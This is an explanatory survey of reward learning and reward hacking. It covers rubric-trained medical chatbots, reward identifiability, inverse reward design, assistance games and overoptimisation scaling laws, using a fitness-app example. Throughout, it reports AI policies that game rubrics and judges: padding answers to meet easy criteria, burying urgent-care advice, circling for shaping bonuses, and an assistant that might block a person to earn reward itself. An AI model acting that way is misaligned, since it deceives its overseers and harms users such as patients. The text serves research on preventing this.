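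Without the rubric, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics are a plausible cause. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward including something, such as a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way an answer can be bloated or wrong. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43% for those rewarding inclusion and fell from 52% to 50% for those penalising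 errors or unwanted content.

HealthBench's own rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, and the reversal was weaker there. Excluding ties, the panel favoured the trained model when judging with the rubric and the original when judging without it on 33% of HealthBench questions, compared with 70% in the main test. This fits the explanation, but the two sets of questions differ in other ways, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding criteria against faults would prevent the decline.

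The 78.4% also depends partly on the wording of the request. The researchers told the panel to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. Many patients would agree with that instruction, but no patients or doctors took part in this comparison.

### Criteria that make up for each other

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduces the reversal but attributes much of it to the weighted sum. Under a weighted sum, an answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up the lost points by meeting several easy criteria, as the long bicarbonate answer did.

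In these experiments, the small model Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The appropriateness score is based on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care in a mass of text.

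The researchers found the problem before any training by editing 300 answers and rescoring them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than rewording an answer changed it.

Their remedy, *ProRubric*, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric has one group for treatment (the dose, the reason for it and the warning) and another for the working. The short answer completes the treatment group and still scores 0.49. The long answer completes neither group, because it recommends the wrong dose and ignores the blood results, so it scores 0.

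If the criteria are independent, raising the chance of meeting one of them now pays

the group's share of the total weight × the chance of meeting all the others in the group

In a group of three, if the policy meets each of the other two criteria half the time, meeting the third adds an average of a quarter of the group's share of the reward. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, meeting the third adds 81%. Meeting an easy criterion in isolation therefore adds little, while meeting the last missing criterion in a nearly complete group adds a lot. ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause. For example, an answer that delays urgent care gets no reward for the group, whatever else it contains.

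| Training reward | Appropriateness | Detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the weighted sum caused some of the loss. Shorter answers recovered almost none of it. In medicine, the single overall score that Gunjal and colleagues had already found best did as well as ProRubric and is simpler. In science, ProRubric gained 7.5 points over the weighted sum, and none of the simpler changes gained more than 3.2.

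Most of the loss remains, however. The reward still adds up the groups' scores, so the policy can make up for failing one group by completing another. ProRubric's answers were also over three times as long as the original model's. Training the model to imitate a set of example answers, with no reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and did about as well as ProRubric on the detailed criteria, though that model did worse on multiple-choice medical and science questions. Still, a rubric reward may not be the best use of good example answers.

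### Attacking the rubric before training

Grouping can't help with a fault that no criterion mentions. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such faults in advance. One language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. In one example, the rubric requires only the capital of France, and the answer names Paris but places it in Asia. If a second model confirms that the answer is seriously flawed, a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria remain. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without a change.

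Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Their rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers, perhaps because some of those faults were imaginary and changing the rubrics to catch them penalised good answers.

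Policies trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, sometimes by very small margins. They also led on every measure that corrects for length and formatting, which suggests that they relied less on padding. But the researchers did not track hacking during training as Mahmoud and colleagues did. The attacker gets at most seven attempts at each rubric, while a policy in training writes many thousands of answers and is reinforced for those that score well. The method also relies on a language model to confirm that an answer is bad, so any fault that model misses stays in the rubric.

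### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can learn to exploit a rubric that never changes. Many rubrics also share general criteria such as "well-organized", so a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn the same points on thousands of questions. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes rubrics less predictable by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. It scores all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

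On average, dropping criteria doesn't change which answers training favours, but it does add noise. The noise is greatest for an answer whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. An answer that is better in many respects keeps its advantage whichever criteria remain. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

Training used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked answers to new questions. When no criteria were dropped from the rubric, the score given by the stronger model on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score given by the training judge rose to 72%. Dropping half the criteria raised the average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping 60% made the medical result slightly worse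 than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric was left.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes the requirement half the time. Block dropping raised the stronger model's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

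Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were close, at 69.8% with dropout and 67.5% without, so a developer who could tell when to stop would gain more from stopping near the peak than from using dropout. Nearly all of these results come from single training runs. Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric never had.

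### Changing the rubric during training

Fan and Yoon (2026) begin *MetaRubric* by testing the judge model. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for some criterion and deleted everything that met it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70%. In one case, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the judge marked the criterion as met even though the answer said only that guidelines vary by region.

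MetaRubric therefore asks the judge for three scores per criterion and uses the lowest:

credit = min(requirement met, required content present, content supported by evidence)

It also trains on pairs of questions that differ in one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, so that a generic response can't do well on both. For most tasks, a small separate model then tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's response, to test whether the response contains the information.

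This is the inner level of a two-level optimisation. The outer level changes the rubric after each training stage. It gives more weight to types of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, but limits the changes so that a minor criterion can't outweigh an essential one. It also rewrites vague criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A rewrite is kept only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference models and a separate review finds that the requirement is unchanged.

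On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research with known answers, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points on three small models. Better training methods that also used a fixed rubric narrowed that lead, and the best of them came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric on the same test. One of these methods did slightly better than MetaRubric on hard medical conversations with one of the models. Each result comes from a single run.

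The finished rubric helps little by itself. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on it, the score on hard medical conversations rose only from 8.8 to 9.0, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary training on a fixed rubric. They suggest that the criteria are suited to the errors a policy makes at a particular stage, so a user who changes policies would have to repeat the process. The outer level also has to preserve the first rubric's requirements, so it can make existing criteria more precise but has no step for adding missing ones.

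## Why human evidence leaves the goal ambiguous, and how to act under that ambiguity

Ratings, comparisons, diaries and rubrics are all evidence about what a person wants. More evidence usually helps, but some ambiguity would remain even if a fitness app could watch its user forever, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every policy is optimal for it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, but they needed an extra rule to choose among them. They picked the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but the researchers chose the rule themselves rather than inferring it from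 the behaviour.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Less silly rewards can be just as hard to tell apart. Take any reward, give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and set

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the situation before a step, s′ is the situation after it, and γ is the discount. Situations where everything is over have a potential of 0. This change is called *potential-based shaping*.

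Suppose a user can stay on the sofa or go to the gym and train. The discount is 0.9, and the potential is 10 at the gym and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the sofa | 1 | 1 |
| Travel to the gym | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Train at the gym | 2 | 2 + 0 − 10 = −8 |
| Total for going and training | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 9 − 0.9 × 8 = 1.8 |

The original reward describes someone who enjoys training, while the shaped one describes someone who loves the journey to the gym and hates the training. Both people go, so no record of their visits can show which of them the user is.

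*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best. It also proves that any other change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. This matters when designers add hints to a reward. A simulated cyclist given a bonus for getting closer to its target learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus again on each lap. With potential-based shaping, moving away from the target subtracts the bonus that approaching it added, so circling gains nothing.

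Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what would remain ambiguous about the reward given an unlimited amount of each kind of evidence (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022).

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Behaviour that is always optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour in which better actions are more likely | Shaping, and how the reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |
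| Comparisons of whole runs, with Bradley-Terry errors | Shaping that gives all starting points the same potential, and rewards for situations that never arise |
| Comparisons of any pieces of runs, with Bradley-Terry errors | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

The last two rows depend on people making mistakes. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person who picks one option over another 88% of the time prefers it more strongly than if they picked it 55% of the time. A person who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of their preferences. If they always choose a hard plan over an easy one, and an easy one over no plan, the app can't tell whether they would prefer the easy plan or a coin toss between the hard plan and no plan.

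Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the app only has to find the best policy in the environment it learned from. Either reward in the gym example would send the user to the gym. (Error-free comparisons are an exception, because the best policy may depend on gambles like that coin toss.)

The ambiguity matters more when the environment changes. Suppose a user jogs in a town where it rains on half the days. The reward might be 2 for a dry jog and 0 for a wet one, or −10 for a dry jog and 12 for a wet one. Both average 1, so if staying in is worth 0.5, both explain why the user jogs. Then the user moves to a town where it rains on 90% of days. A jog is now worth 0.2 on average under the first reward and 9.8 under the second, so staying in is better under the first and jogging is better under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances of an action's outcomes have changed,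 a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any average value. Their proof relies on rewards that can depend on how an action turns out, as in the jogging example.

Shaping preserves the best choice when the weather changes, but not when the discount changes. If γ falls to 0.4, going to the gym is worth 0.8 under the original reward, which is less than the sofa, but 5.8 under the shaped reward.

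Asking the user to compare a dry jog with a wet one would settle the jogging question. Watching the user in several places also helps, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows how a series of experiments can narrow down the reward. Without such evidence, a system needs some rule for choosing among policies that the available evidence supports equally well, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*.

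### Telling goals from mistakes

All of this assumes that the program knows how people turn their goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which stands for everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including bad habits and errors. If π is the person's policy, an explanation of it is any pair for which

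p(R) = π

Consider the user who says they want to get fit and spends nine evenings out of ten on the sofa. These explanations all predict the same evenings:

| What the user wants | How the user chooses |
|---|---|
| To get fit | Sensibly, except when tired |
| Exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| The opposite of what they do | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By reflex |
| To become less fit | Like the first user, but treating every goal as its opposite |

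Watching the user in more places doesn't help, because each explanation can also account for the new behaviour. Whatever policy the app follows, there is some reward that fits the evidence under which its regret (the true value it loses) is at least half the worst possible.

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The explanation that a person wants nothing and acts by reflex adds only a line or two to that program, so it is among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a line or two, so wanting to get fit and wanting to become less fit are about equally simple explanations.

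They argue that the explanation most people would accept is much longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include that difference. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and program length depends on the programming language. But simplicity can't separate a goal from its opposite even if the conjecture is false.

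A user's statement that they want to get fit is also behaviour. Someone who didn't want to get fit, and who always said the opposite of what they meant, would say the same thing, so the statement is evidence of the user's goal only if the app assumes that people mostly mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this *normative*, because they can't be learned from observation alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree about when somebody is acting against their own interests.

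### Assuming that people are roughly rational

In practice, the modest assumption that people choose better options more often may be enough. The Bradley-Terry formula already assumes this, and multiplying each reward in it by a number β (beta) sets how reliably they do so. At β = 0 people choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the better option. Researchers often set β to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tests whether measuring β works better.

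The experiment used a grid of coloured squares, and the program had to work out how much each colour was worth. In a calibration stage, a simulated person received four known rewards and gave five pieces of feedback on each. The program chose the β that best explained this feedback, then used it to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces. When the simulated person made random errors of the kind the formula describes, the measured β worked about as well as the true one. With very noisy feedback, the measured β worked much better than the default of 1.

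The researchers then gave the simulated people systematic biases. Measuring β reduced regret for people who were short-sighted and for people who paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not for those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A program given the exact bias often did far better than one that only measured β, so treating a bias as random error removes only part of the regret it causes.

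Overestimating people's rationality did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the true reward puts a rest day 2 points above a hard session, and the user picks the hard session by mistake. If the assumed rationality, β, is 1, that mistake has a probability of 12% under the true reward. If β is 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake almost rules out the true reward. A low β keeps more rewards plausible, and Ghosal and colleagues recommend choosing a low value when there is no good estimate.

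The best kind of feedback to request also depends on β. The program learned more from demonstrations when people were reliable and more from comparisons when they were unreliable, because choosing between two options leaves fewer ways to go wrong. In a small study, seven people gave both kinds of feedback, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Measuring β improved what the program learned from demonstrations, made little difference for comparisons, and helped most when the program could choose which to request.

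These experiments don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. The calibration stage works because the researchers tell people which reward to pursue. Once the goal is known, the program can infer the planner from behaviour, but applying it elsewhere requires the mild normative assumption that people plan the same way there. That assumption would be less safe for the user on the sofa, who could answer every calibration question carefully at lunchtime and still give up at eight in the evening.

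### The pointers problem

Even with a perfect account of someone's mistakes, it may be unclear what their goal refers to. John Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things they can only infer, such as other people's happiness. They also care about the things themselves rather than their estimates of them. A parent wants their child to be safe, and a convincing false report of the child's safety doesn't satisfy that wish.

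Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person doesn't notice it in most of the pictures and ranks a world lower only when its picture includes a news broadcast showing mass graves. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news. More pictures chosen in the same way would strengthen that conclusion.

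Actions don't resolve the ambiguity either. People can care about the happiness of strangers they will never affect, so their choices contain no information about how much they care.

Sometimes what a person wants involves something that doesn't exist. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Similarly, a fitness app might have a user who wants to flush out "toxins" that match no substance in the body. If the app adopts the user's model of the world, it will make bad predictions about diets, but if it uses its own model, the goal refers to nothing. "Fit" is a milder case because it does refer to something, though the app's readings of heart rate, sleep and steps may not capture it.

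A language model can probably interpret "fit" the way most people do, and it could be used to explain that no such toxins exist. That solves part of the problem, since a user who learns this may decide they actually wanted to feel less tired. But interpreting a goal correctly doesn't make a system pursue it. The reward still has to depend on the user's fitness. If it depends on the user's reports instead, even a system that interprets "fit" perfectly can earn more reward by making the user feel fitter than they are.

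### Treating a written reward as evidence

One response is to stop treating the reward that somebody wrote down as the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as a clue to what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V)

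The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". V is the average true reward that a robot would earn in the training environment by following the written reward, and β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The last factor, the *prior*, is how plausible each true reward was before anyone wrote anything.

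In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training map has only dirt, grass and targets, so she doesn't think about lava and her reward gives it no penalty. A robot that follows the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route. But any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour on the training map, so the written reward gives no evidence about lava's true value, and the robot should remain uncertain about it.

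A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still drive into it. Suppose a shortcut across one square of lava saves time worth 2 points, and the robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. The shortcut is then worth −8, 2 or 12 more than the detour. The average is 2, so a robot that maximises the average drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

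In simulations, this kept the robot out of lava far more often than following the written reward did. It also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree. The robot went to the target that both sensors detected, although the written reward relied on only one of them. The drawback is excessive caution, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. An app built this way might never suggest swimming to someone whose only exercise has been walking.

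### Assistance games

In inverse reward design, the machine receives one message from the designer and then acts. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act in the same environment and earn the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defined this version of the game. Because the machine's reward depends on a goal it can't see, it benefits from learning about that goal as it works, and the person benefits from being understood. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In those games, the person chose some actions to teach the machine, and the machine interpreted them as teaching.

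For years researchers could solve only tiny games, with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. Both players gain 1 point whenever either of them places or breaks a block correctly, and lose 1 point whenever either does so incorrectly.

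A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, it mainly learned that placing or breaking blocks usually lost points, so it ended up building almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, another predicts the person's next action, and a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero uses both predictions to plan.

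Training needed a simulated person. Simulated people that only maximised the reward built far too fast, finishing at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. Those that only imitated recorded players were too slow, finishing 30% to 41%. Simulated people that combined imitation with planning finished 75% and still predicted real people's actions fairly well. The recordings came from only five people.

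They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like ordinary language models, all working with this simulated person on new houses:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person will do | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
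| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. With its help, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. Players particularly liked how it responded to corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

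The shared reward is important. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried training the standard method with a reward only for the assistant's own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero has no access to the blueprint while it helps, but its training used thousands of simulated games in which a program had the blueprint and counted correct blocks. The approach therefore still needs a metric during training, though not when the assistant is in use. Nobody has a collection of exact specifications for goals like "improve my fitness". For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose using a large set of written task descriptions, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the task is complete. An assistant that fooled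 the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. But judge models have weaknesses that policies trained on rubrics have already learned to exploit.

### When to ask

A system that is uncertain about the goal can also ask the user. Suppose a user wants to "get fitter" and the app assigns equal probability to endurance and strength. A plan for the right one is worth 10, a plan for the wrong one 2, and a mixed plan 7 either way. Interrupting the user subtracts 1. Without asking, the app's best choice is the mixed plan, worth 7. Asking and getting a truthful answer is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the app should ask. If the app is already 95% sure that the user means endurance, choosing the endurance plan without asking is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6. This is more than 9, so the app should not ask.

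Here the app asks questions without being programmed to, because its reward depends on the true goal and it is uncertain what that goal is. A chatbot trained on ratings of single answers has less reason to ask, because a clarifying question may get a lower rating than a confident guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the best use of their robot's uncertainty would be to ask the designer questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed that idea.

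### When the true goal is not among the hypotheses

The same arithmetic can also lead the app to stop asking questions after it has assigned a high probability to the wrong goal. If its only possible goals are endurance and strength, and the user wants relief from back pain, each answer will still shift probability between those two. In the earlier example of the user with a bad knee, the app had no feature for hills, and every answer raised the probability it assigned to the wrong weight.

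Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes the true reward or something close to it. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives a similar condition for any learner that treats reward signals as evidence of a hidden value. The learner's estimates converge on that value if its model is right and the evidence isn't systematically misleading. If the true value is healthy eating but the signal is sugar, for example, the estimates don't converge on the true value.

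A cautious robot can avoid a danger that its hypotheses don't name. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a harder version of the lava test in which the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor readings per square. Lava produced readings unlike anything in training, and some of the rewards consistent with the training map penalised those readings, so the robot avoided lava. The test was much harder when a program first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because lava then sometimes appeared to be a target. This suggests giving a learner a broad range of raw measurements as well as processed features, although the larger set of hypotheses then takes more evidence to narrow down.

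A poor fit can also be a sign that a program's assumptions are wrong. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated extremely optimistic people, none of the rewards they sampled explained the behaviour well. But a good fit doesn't guarantee that a reward is correct. For extremely short-sighted people, many rewards fitted well, and the program couldn't determine which was the true one.

Neither remedy helps if the data contain no sign of what matters. Lava changed the robot's sensor readings, but a sore knee may not change the user's heart rate, sleep or step count until they stop walking. By then, the app's most useful question would be an open one, such as whether anything hurts.

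## What strong optimisation does to an imperfect reward

An imperfect reward can track quality well on ordinary behaviour and still produce bad results when a system searches hard for the highest score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example with three possible outputs, which could be fitness plans written by a chatbot. The learned reward puts 60% of its weight on a plan's true quality and 40% on something irrelevant, such as how confident the plan sounds.

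| Plan | How often the chatbot writes it | True quality | Confident tone | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The learned reward correlates with true quality at 0.88 across the plans the chatbot writes now. But plan C has the highest reward and the lowest quality. If the chatbot learns to write only plan C, average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

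Milder training would have helped. Suppose training multiplies each plan's original probability by e^(b × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger b means stronger optimisation.

| b | Share of plan A | Share of plan C | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 28 | 92% | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 77% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
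| 200 | 31% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, training mostly replaces B with A, and quality rises. Once b exceeds about 28, training replaces A with C, which raises the reward by 0.02 and lowers quality by 0.46.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

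J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching policies can raise one return while lowering the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or leave it.

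The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

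With a finite list of policies, there are safe proxies that differ from the true reward. The condition for this, as corrected in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), is that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) must not all lie on one line.

The definition is so strict that it counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if no training process would ever move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and stress that hackability doesn't guarantee hacking.

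*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking more loosely, relative to a trusted starting policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the situations and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the starting policy earned. Plan C meets this definition because the correlation was 0.88 and quality fell below the original 0.74.

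### Leaving something out

Omitting a feature from a reward causes a more predictable failure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world, which all compete for limited resources. A robot optimises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes.

Take two goods, training (x) and rest (y), measured so that a negative number means a deficit. The user's resources limit them to x + y ≤ 4, and the harm from having too little of either doubles with each unit lost:

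true value = −(2⁻ˣ + 2⁻ʸ)

An app rewarded only for training moves down this table:

| Training | Rest | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | −4.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −16.00 |

The user benefits until training and rest are equal, then loses more than they gained. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level, under two conditions. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any chosen level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If rest could not drop below 0, the loss here would stop at −1.06. The first condition fails if the true value is x + y, because swapping rest for training then leaves the true value unchanged.

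The theorem holds whatever method the robot uses to optimise, but it describes a robot that keeps optimising until it reaches the proxy's limit. It doesn't establish how soon the harm begins.

### The overoptimisation curve

Finding out when the harm begins requires comparing the learned reward with the true one throughout training, which would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

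They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point using the *KL divergence*:

KL = sum over answers of new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

This is 0 if nothing has changed and large if the new policy concentrates on answers that used to be rare. For the fitness plans, it is 0.59 at the best point and 3.91 when the chatbot writes only C. With d = √KL, the gold score followed these curves:

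- choosing the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gains and β how quickly they turn into losses. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the first curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25 and returns to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

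Larger proxy models gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

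√min(log M, K)

Increasing the number of comparisons M from a thousand to a million doubles log M, so in theory it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Under the same formula, the limit K on optimisation should grow with log M, because a lower limit wastes data and a higher one risks overoptimisation.

They tested how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M explained 99.0%, so it is clearer that the peak grows slowly than exactly which formula it follows. The theory assumes that the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve, and nobody has yet tested the formula on human preferences.

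Optimising an imperfect reward does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks answers perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. Other errors can make quality fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An error can also slow training without causing reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that if a bad answer gets a middling reward, the policy may get stuck near it on the way to a better one.

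### Rare but very large errors

A KL limit works by penalising behaviour that is rare under the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail when the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger.

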